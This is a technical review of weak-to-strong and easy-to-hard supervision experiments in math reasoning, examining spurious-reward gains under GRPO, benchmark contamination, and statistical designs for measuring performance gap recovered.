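Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group and less on groups further away, where they sometimes did worse than before training. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across groups, while Llama models mostly did not improve.

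Memorization may have affected Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scale, because a problem looks easy if many models get it right from memory. The hardest groups should therefore contain fewer memorized problems than a set that people rated as hard, so training on easy problems would have fewer memorized answers to unlock. Kordi and colleagues also started from chat models, which already know how to present an answer, whereas Hase and colleagues mostly used base models. If much of the gains Hase and colleagues found came from learning the format, chat models should gain less, whether the format unlocked skill or recall. Kordi and colleagues could not rule out contamination in their own benchmarks either.

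The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 easier task instances and found that every method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped on harder instances. Reinforcement learning helped most. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not contradict the success of evaluators and reinforcement learning on MATH.

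But reinforcement learning on easy problems does not always work best. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on levels 4 and 5 did better at every level than models trained on levels 1 to 3. A model trained on level 1 scored 97.5% at that level and 32.5% at level 5. The paper attributes this drop to shallow heuristics, but level 5 would also be harder for a model with sound methods, so the comparison with models trained on hard problems is more convincing.

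Easy-to-hard methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to memorization, which clean test problems would not fix. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* trained a linear probe on simple number comparisons and used it to pick the correct solution from a pair for a GSM8K problem. The probe's accuracy fell when the researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with it.

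### Harder problems that the model has not seen

Generated problems remove most of the opportunity to recall memorized answers, and models can still generalize from easy to hard on them. *Train Once, Answer All* replaced 0.09% of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining data with generated school math problems. The model then solved problems more complex than any of the generated ones it had trained on, in a test with about 8,000 problems per difficulty class and no solutions in common with the training set. Because the model learned the skill from the generated problems during pretraining, the experiment shows that such skill can extend to harder problems, but not that a few easy examples can elicit it.

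In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the oversight setting. They wrote 40 generators of roughly AIME-level problems, with programs to compute the answers. For each generator, they trained Qwen models on problems up to a complexity cutoff and tested them on problems above it. For example, a model might train on counting rectangles in an octagon and then have to count them in a dodecagon.

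Reinforcement learning clearly helped on problems of medium complexity but did little for the most complex ones, and the gains varied by subject. Models also struggled to combine skills they had learned separately, and improved little or not at all on problems that needed a new approach. Qwen's memorization of MATH-500 cannot explain the gains on freshly generated problems, although familiarity with the problem types still could.

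Two studies of multi-step tasks found a similar limit:

- *Composition Collapse* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tasks of limited depth. Gains at greater depths were only 0.21 times as large as those at the trained depths. Adding depth 6 to the training data improved results at depth 6 by 7 points but did not help at depth 8.
- *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) used generated programming tasks. Training at one depth helped weakly at the next depth and hardly at all beyond it.

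Neither study used competition math, but both found, as *OMEGA* did, that training on easy problems helps most on problems slightly harder than the training set. If the same holds for human supervision, people would need to keep supervising problems fairly close in difficulty to the ones they care about, not just the easiest ones.

Results on real competitions are harder to interpret. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K questions without their answers, using a method that makes the model favor solutions to which it already assigns high probability. Its accuracy on the AIME, which is much harder than GSM8K, rose from 4.17% to 10.83%, the same as with reinforcement learning on correct answers.

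The test pooled the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with four attempts at each, so the improvement amounts to 16 more correct attempts out of 240. Four memorized problems from 2024 could account for all 16 if training made the model give the stored answer every time, and a method that favors probable solutions might well do that. Separate scores for the two years would help, since a similar gain on the 2025 problems would be hard to attribute to recall in a model trained before that exam.

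## Gains from random and incorrect rewards

A model's score on competition problems can rise even when training rewards its solutions at random. Researchers call a reward spurious if it is random, incorrect or otherwise unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every solution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a 50% chance of a reward, whether it was right or wrong. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded only correct solutions.

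This is a problem for oversight experiments, which usually judge supervision by how much the supervised model improves. Suppose a weak model grades a strong model's solutions, and the strong model's score rises by 21 points. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards produced a gain of that size, closing 74% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on correct answers (21.4 / 29.1). A gain under weak supervision therefore doesn't show that the supervision worked, whether the gain comes from memorized answers or from skill.

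### How GRPO uses a reward

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program normally checks each final answer against a key. Their training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, say eight.
2. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
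3. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the solution did than the rest of its group.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in solutions with a negative one.

The advantage of solution *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do.

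GRPO also limits how far one batch of solutions can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. The token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

to the training objective, where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once its probability has fallen by 20%.

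A spurious reward changes only step 2. Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards can't be helping just by rewarding mostly correct solutions. If most of the rewarded solutions are correct, then so are most of the penalized ones, and the two effects cancel.

### Which models gain

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of math problems with five different rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

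| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers still reinforces mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones. A solution must also state its answer in the proper format to match the wrong label, so this is partly a format reward. The random reward depends on neither correctness nor format, yet it still improved scores when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though not always at the same speed. It had no effect at 0%, where every advantage is zero.

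Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. Similarly, two published methods of weak supervision worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others. One method trains on a single labeled problem, and the other rewards majority answers on the test problems themselves.

This is worrying because so much of the research uses Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of reward errors. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One of the reviewed studies reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed. An experimenter who tested only Qwen would conclude that a supervisor can be wrong often without doing much harm.

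When the same study reversed the rewards on half of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn. Such rewards are right half the time, so on average they are no more informative than random rewards. Gains from random rewards evidently depend on details of the training setup as well as on the model.

### How a random reward can push in one direction

Clipping is one possible reason that training on random rewards changes a model in a consistent direction, even if the random advantages average out to zero. While a token's probability stays within the clip range, updates that raise it and updates that lower it cancel on average. Outside the range, clipping removes only the updates that would move the probability further away, so the remaining updates bring it back.

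Wu and colleagues show why clipping favors tokens that are already likely. With ε = 0.2, a token at probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can't reach because no probability can exceed 1. The same is true of any token above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Clipping therefore affects the token only at its lower limit of 0.68. If chance takes it below that, the remaining updates raise it again, which gives it a net upward bias. A token at probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from both sides, so it has almost no net bias. GRPO redraws the limits each time the model writes new solutions, so a small bias can add up over many rounds.

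On this account, clipping causes random rewards to make a model more likely to do what it was already very likely to do. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Without clipping, the runs did not reproduce the gains, although some improved or got worse by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They derived an upper bound on clipping's effect under random rewards and argue that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They propose that accurate models suffer less from random rewards because these models write fewer wrong solutions for the rewards to reinforce. This is a better explanation of why random rewards don't harm strong models than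 of why those models improve.

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean the effect is not limited to Qwen-Math. But they tested mainly on MATH-500, and Llama may have seen some of that benchmark too. They cite another group that found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to flaws in evaluation.

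Even if clipping causes the gains, that wouldn't show whether the model relies on a memorized answer, a familiar method or the habit of putting an answer in a box, since all three can consist of high-probability tokens.

### Gains that a change of prompt can match

Much of the gain on MATH-500 seems to come from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, but Shao and colleagues tested it with Qwen's official system prompt. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the official chat template lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6%. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% that the untrained model scored without a template. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

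Other changes to the prompt have similar effects. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Random rewards fail a similar comparison with the placeholder prompt.

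Wu and colleagues take the return to the score achieved without the template as a sign of recall, but their results suggest that the template also suppresses skill. The next table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | Without template (%) | With template (%) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 29% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 37% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 49% |
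| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 39% |

The model shows no sign of having seen the last two sets, yet the template reduced its accuracy on them by a larger proportion than on MATH-500. Training that improves the model's performance with the template could therefore raise its scores without any recall of memorized answers.

Some of the accuracy regained on MATH-500 may still come from recall. When the model saw only 60% of each problem, the template reduced its accuracy by 62%, about twice the relative loss on complete problems. The template might specifically interfere with recall of memorized text, or it might simply make the model try to answer the fragment instead of continuing it.

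Shao and colleagues focus on a different behavior, which they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it used code and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its solutions.

The model may have used code on easier problems, so a direct intervention is better evidence. Making it begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

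Code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward worked as well on MATH-500 as before. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B does worse with code than without it, yet when Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it with random rewards in *Mirage or Method?*, its use of code rose from 89.1% to 94.2% and its MATH-500 score rose by 16.7 points. A switch to a better style of reasoning does not explain that gain.

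Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy on common benchmark problems when the numbers change, which a model that only repeated stored answers could not do. But it stops reasoning in code when the same problem is set in a different story. It may have learned a general method in pretraining that it uses only when the wording is familiar.

### Wu and colleagues' test on random arithmetic

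Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether spurious rewards would still work where recall was impossible. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. It joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in anything from 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. One of the 5-step problems is

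$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model almost never gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it hardly anything to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

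where the small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns more than 0.999. An answer of 8600 is off by 14, so it loses the whole first half of the reward but almost none of the second, and earns about 0.5.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing in each case. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts. With random rewards, or rewards for common wrong answers, training was unstable, and the gains were slight at best on 5-step problems and faded on 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when they inverted the reward so that better answers earned less. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination, because a model that improved through mathematical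 strength should have improved on these problems too.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's solutions before and after training. On MATH-500, the overlap in wording was 0.60 after random rewards and 0.56 after correct ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. On both sets of arithmetic problems, it was about 0.25 after random rewards. They take the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized solutions. The overlap might also mean that the model had a consistent way of solving ordinary competition problems, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs.

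### Is random arithmetic a fair substitute?

RandomCalculation rules out recall, but it also differs from competition problems in other ways. A competition problem requires the solver to find a method, after which the arithmetic is usually short. In RandomCalculation the method is obvious, and the difficulty is carrying out many steps without a mistake. The reward and the measure of success also differ, since both depend on how close an answer is to the correct one.

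The biggest difference between MATH-500 and 10-step arithmetic is how confident the model is. Wu and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the numbers in its final answers. It was consistently high on MATH-500 but varied widely on 10-step arithmetic, where 0.5 was a typical value. By their own clipping argument, a random reward has little effect on a token with a probability of 0.5. Random rewards should therefore fail on 10-step arithmetic for any model this unsure, even if contamination had no part in the MATH-500 gains. A model can be confident of an answer because it memorized it, but also because it has just worked it out correctly.

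Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the RandomCalculation problems are new to the model, and the model isn't good at them. The experiment can't show which of these differences stopped the random rewards from working.

Recent competition problems are a closer match to MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this difference, since the model had seen some of the 2024 problems. But the model also started from a much lower score on the 2025 exam. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the template lowered its score by 6.9 points on AIME 2024 and only 3.3 on AIME 2025, so there were fewer lost points to recover on the newer exam.

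A better test would use problems that a model has not seen but can often solve.

### Gains without contamination

*Mirage or Method?* reports such a test. It explains the gains by arguing that spurious rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test problems. The paper measures this ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a high pass@k can solve a problem, but perhaps not reliably, and even a poor training signal might make it more reliable.

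The tests included KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to require little outside knowledge. For these puzzles, the researchers trained the models on a different collection of logic problems. The table shows accuracy in percent. BBH is an older collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model | Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
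| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Training with random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on the Operation puzzles in KOR-Bench and also improved Llama's. Memorized test answers can't explain these gains, because KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after both models. Neither model could complete a single Operation puzzle from part of its text, though that alone would be weak evidence against memorization. Code reasoning can't explain Llama's gain, because Llama used no code on these puzzles before or after training with random rewards.

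Better formatting might explain Llama's gain. Its score rose by 8.8 points with random rewards, 9.6 with incorrect rewards and 8.4 with a reward for format alone, so the choice of reward hardly mattered. Formatting explains Qwen's gain less well, because Qwen gained 26.4 points from random rewards and only 10.0 from the format reward.

Prior proficiency doesn't predict every result either. Qwen started with a higher score on BBH than on the Operation puzzles, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. *Mirage or Method?* classes both models as weak on BBH because it measures proficiency by pass@k, not by the score from a single attempt. Both models are supposed to be strong on the Counterfactual puzzles, but rewarding wrong answers lowered Qwen's score on them by 4.4 points.

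If *Mirage or Method?* is right, random rewards can elicit real skill. That would be good news about what these models can do, but it would not justify crediting the weak supervisor with the gain in an experiment. The model would already have had the skill, and a reward containing no information would have been enough to bring out much of it.

### Random rewards as a probe of capability

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used random rewards to measure how much a model can improve when nothing in the reward indicates which answers are correct. It tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on generated school math problems in the style of GSM8K.

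The checkpoints went through three stages:

- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point on average.
- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3.
- Soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

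Mao and colleagues argue that leaked answers can't explain the whole effect, because the test problems were newly generated. The task-focused text may well have made the model familiar with this type of problem, but that familiarity still counts as a skill, though a narrow one.

The gains were also erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. The checkpoint after 50 billion tokens of mid-training was not among those three, although it started from a higher score (20.5%) than the one after 5 billion. Starting accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a random reward will help.

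Mao and colleagues then tested Chen and colleagues' proposal that accurate models gain because they write fewer wrong solutions. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same solutions with the same random rewards. With solutions from the pretraining checkpoint, the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. With solutions from the mid-training checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the solutions and the model trained on them.

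In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run, as long as the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem and show its reasoning. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. The training contained no math problems or answers, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. More likely, it became better at doing what the instruction asked. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be as superficial as a better way of choosing tokens.

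### A claimed circuit for memorized answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy trained on spurious rewards. They claim to have found a circuit inside the model that retrieves memorized answers. In their account, layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and the layers after them adapt to the result.

Part of the evidence comes from perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. When Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. Llama's perplexity rose on both. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer, which is plausible and fits the strong evidence that Qwen has seen MATH-500.

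They also tried to remove the effect. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. Restoring the original weights in the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on these problems from 98% to 86% in MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% in Minerva Math. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70%.

Defining a leaked problem this way assumes the experiment's conclusion, since a model can also start to get a problem right because it has learned the format. The definition requires the original model to have failed the MATH-500 problems in this test, but it scored 78% on them, so many must have been problems that it solves under some conditions and not others. Minerva Math is a poor example of contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its problems, yet restoring the layers had a larger effect there than on MATH-500.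 This suggests that the layers do something other than retrieve memorized answers.

Yan and colleagues also raised or lowered accuracy about 4 percentage points by strengthening or weakening ten neurons in layer 18. They chose these neurons partly because they promoted the correct answer's tokens, so strengthening them could help a model whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it. However, the same intervention had no clear effect on LiveMathBench.

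In a final test, the researchers used a probe to flag suspicious problems and weakened selected neurons only on those. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and the model could no longer solve 19 of the 128 after the intervention. The probe flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the researchers didn't intervene there and the scores could not change. The test shows that the probe can tell MATH-500 from newer benchmarks and that some of the gains on MATH-500 depend on these neurons. It doesn't show that the neurons are useless for solving new problems.

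### Where the explanations make different predictions

Explanations based on recall and on prior skill often predict the same result, because Qwen is also good at most of the benchmarks it has seen.

| Result | If the gains are recall | If the gains are prior skill |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 but not Llama | expected | expected |
| They help less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 | expected | expected, because Qwen starts lower on AIME 2025 |
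| They fail on 10-step arithmetic | expected | expected, because Qwen is unsure of its answers |
| They help Qwen on the Operation puzzles | not expected | expected |
| They sometimes help OLMo-2 on generated problems | not expected | expected, but not with such erratic gains |
| Answer perplexity falls on MATH-500 while full-text perplexity rises | expected | not clearly predicted |

The results on the Operation puzzles and the generated problems show that random rewards can raise scores without recall, but recall may still have contributed on MATH-500, where Qwen had memorized many problems. Learning the format is compatible with both recall and reasoning, because a model has to present its answer properly to get credit, whether it remembered the answer or worked it out.

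In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi call the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They find agreement on one practical point, that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

The size of that problem varies widely between tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 13.5 points on MATH-500 and 28.8 on the Operation puzzles. A supervisor that was right half the time would be hard to distinguish from a perfect one in the first of these comparisons and much easier to distinguish in the last.

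## Experimental designs that separate recall from skill

Testing a model on problems it has never seen rules out recalled answers. It doesn't show that the supervision improved the model's scores, because random rewards can also raise scores on new problems. To claim that a weak supervisor brought out a strong model's mathematical skill, a study needs both kinds of evidence, and most designs provide only one.

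### Problems newer than the models

The simplest design tests the strong model on problems from a competition held after every model in the study finished training. This includes the weak supervisor, any judge and any model that wrote training data, since each could bring old solutions into the experiment. Researchers compare the strong model's scores on these problems before and after weak supervision. If the scores improve, recall can't be the reason, except on the occasional problem that had already appeared elsewhere in similar form.

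Competition problems are free, but there are few of them. The four final-answer competitions that *MathArena* used in 2025 had 130 problems in total: 30 each from the AIME, the HMMT and Brown University's olympiad, and 40 from Carnegie Mellon's competition. Testing over 50 models on these and 32 other problems cost about $2,000. Many of the problems are also too hard for the small open models used in oversight studies. If a model solves only 5% of a test, the gap between supervisor and ceiling can only be small.

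Dekoninck and colleagues, who run MathArena, take questions from new research papers instead of waiting for the next competition. A language model rejects about 95% of papers based on their abstracts, then writes questions from the full text of the rest and checks them. A person reviews the results. A monthly edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes one day of human work. This method suits studies of frontier models, but small models have even more difficulty with research questions than with competition problems.

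### How many problems a PGR needs

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points on one year's 30 AIME problems and 1.4 points on GSM1k's 1,205 problems.

More attempts per problem reduce uncertainty less than they seem to. *MathArena* has each model answer every problem four times and treats each answer as a separate trial, which gives an uncertainty of 4.6 points for 30 problems. That is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would vary if the model took the same exam again. It is too small for a claim about competition problems in general, because repeated attempts at one problem don't show how the model would do on others.

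Performance gap recovered (PGR) is much noisier than a single score because it divides by a gap. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is *G*, and chance affects the three scores independently and about equally, then

$$\text{SE}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1 + \text{PGR}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2}$$

The table applies this to a true PGR of 0.5, with scores around 50%.

| Test problems | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard error of PGR, 10-point gap | Standard error of PGR, 30-point gap |
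|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 130 | 4.4 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 1,205 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With 30 problems and a 10-point gap, performance gap recovered (PGR) is close to meaningless. The gap has a standard error of 13 points, so the measured ceiling would fall below the supervisor in about one repetition in five. Even with 1,205 problems, the 95% interval for PGR runs from about 0.15 to 0.85.

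Testing all three models on the same problems reduces noise, because an unusually hard set lowers all three scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors shrink by about 30%. Choosing models with a wider gap helps more. Tripling the gap cuts the error to a third, which would otherwise take nine times as many problems.

In *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) ran a sensible contamination check, but it was too small to be conclusive. They gave Qwen1.5-4B more training on mathematical text and used GSM8K examples to adjust what the model learned to predict from it. This beat ordinary training on the same text by 2.5 points on GSM8K. After they removed near copies of GSM8K and MATH problems from the text, the advantage was 0.8 points, or about 11 of the 1,319 test problems. A difference that small could be due to chance, but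 the true advantage could also still be 2.5 points.

### Private sets and generated problems

Researchers who need a thousand new problems can pay people to write them and keep the set private. They can then run the same experiment on the private set and on the old benchmark it imitates. If the gain appears on both, recall of test answers doesn't explain it. GSM1k cost about $149 per problem. At that price, the roughly 3,750 problems needed for a PGR standard error of 0.1 with a 10-point gap would cost about $560,000. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions, had a $500,000 prize pool. *MathArena* also objects that outsiders can't check results on private sets and that their owners may give some organizations access but not others.

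Generating problems only requires writing a program, which can then produce as many as needed. Like private sets, generated problems rule out recall of specific answers but not familiarity with a type of problem.

Researchers can easily overestimate how much evidence generated problems provide. If a model can't do one problem from a template, it probably can't do the others either. With *m* versions of each template and a correlation of *r* between their results, *n* problems are worth only

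$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For example, 2,000 problems from 200 templates are worth about 540 if *r* is 0.3. Twenty more templates would add more information than a thousand more versions of the existing ones.

### Models with searchable training data

When a model's training text is public, researchers can sort existing problems into seen and unseen. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training data included GSM8K's training problems. It treated GSM8K's test problems and GSM1k as unseen. The table shows percent accuracy on a single attempt.

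| Model size and last stage of training | GSM8K training problems (seen) | GSM8K test problems (unseen) | GSM1k (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 21.5 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 74.3 | 66.6 |
| 13B, supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 64.9 | 58.0 |
| 13B, reinforcement learning | 85.7 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 79.9 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
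| 32B, reinforcement learning | 90.1 | 87.6 | 82.4 |

The models scored 2.5 to 5.9 points higher on the seen problems. This is a fairly good estimate of the effect of exposure, because both sets come from the same collection. But five of the six models scored 5 to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K's test problems, although people found GSM1k slightly easier. The models may have adapted to GSM8K's style, or the training data may contain reworded test problems that the search missed.

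They conclude that difficulty matters more than exposure in mathematical reasoning, partly because most of the models did better on the unseen GSM8K test than on seen problems from another collection, MetaMath. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of exposure, since the two collections differ in difficulty.

Ye and colleagues also found that the 32B model was about 84% accurate at judging whether its own answers were right on factual questions about academic material in its training data, but only about 54% accurate on questions about events after training. If the same were true of mathematics, methods that use the model's own judgment in place of labels, such as Internal Coherence Maximization, would look better on old benchmarks than on new problems. The drop may be exaggerated, though, because the study kept only the later questions that all three model sizes had failed in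 every one of 11 attempts.

This design requires no new problems, only enough computing power to search the training data. Its main drawback is a limited choice of models, because few developers publish their training data.

### Exposing a model to half of the problems

Researchers can also create the contamination themselves. In a math version of the crossover design that Singh used in *LeakScale*, they would write new problems, train one copy of the strong model on the solutions to half of them, and train a second copy on the solutions to the other half. They would put both copies through the same weak supervision and compare the results on each problem between the copy that had seen its solution and the copy that hadn't. This controls for differences in difficulty between problems.

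The design doubles the number of training runs. It also measures only the effect of the amount of exposure that the researchers chose. They usually add this exposure in a late round of fine-tuning, which may not resemble the exposure Qwen or Llama had in pretraining.

For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted test questions during pretraining, at far greater expense. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, using fewer of these counts for small test sets, and trained matching models without the insertions. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, so it hardly changed the models otherwise. Other researchers can use the models for free, but none of the inserted test sets is about mathematics.

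### Supervision that contains no information

To measure how much of a gain comes from training itself, researchers repeat the experiment with uninformative supervision, using either random rewards or the weak supervisor's labels shuffled among the examples. If the gain is the same as in the original experiment, the supervisor's judgments contributed nothing. This control doesn't separate recall from skill, since random rewards might elicit either.

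Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards provide no information about which answers are correct, because the rewards don't depend on the answers. The proof covers only the rewards, so this information can still enter the experiment if researchers use test scores to decide when to stop training or which run to report. To prevent this, they should fix the number of training steps beforehand and report every run.

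These designs also need enough runs. Mao and colleagues used up to 32 per condition because some runs improved a great deal and others didn't improve at all.

Shuffled labels hurt a model more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, because they directly teach it to answer at random. A weak supervisor could therefore beat this control without eliciting anything from the model. For supervised fine-tuning, a fairer control is to train on examples that teach only the format, such as the trivial questions that Hase and colleagues used.

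As a control, Ke and Fanti replaced the signal from GSM8K examples with random numbers. The model then scored 54.3%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training and 59.0% for their method. The signal therefore mattered, but the result doesn't show whether it led the model toward general skill or toward text resembling the test.

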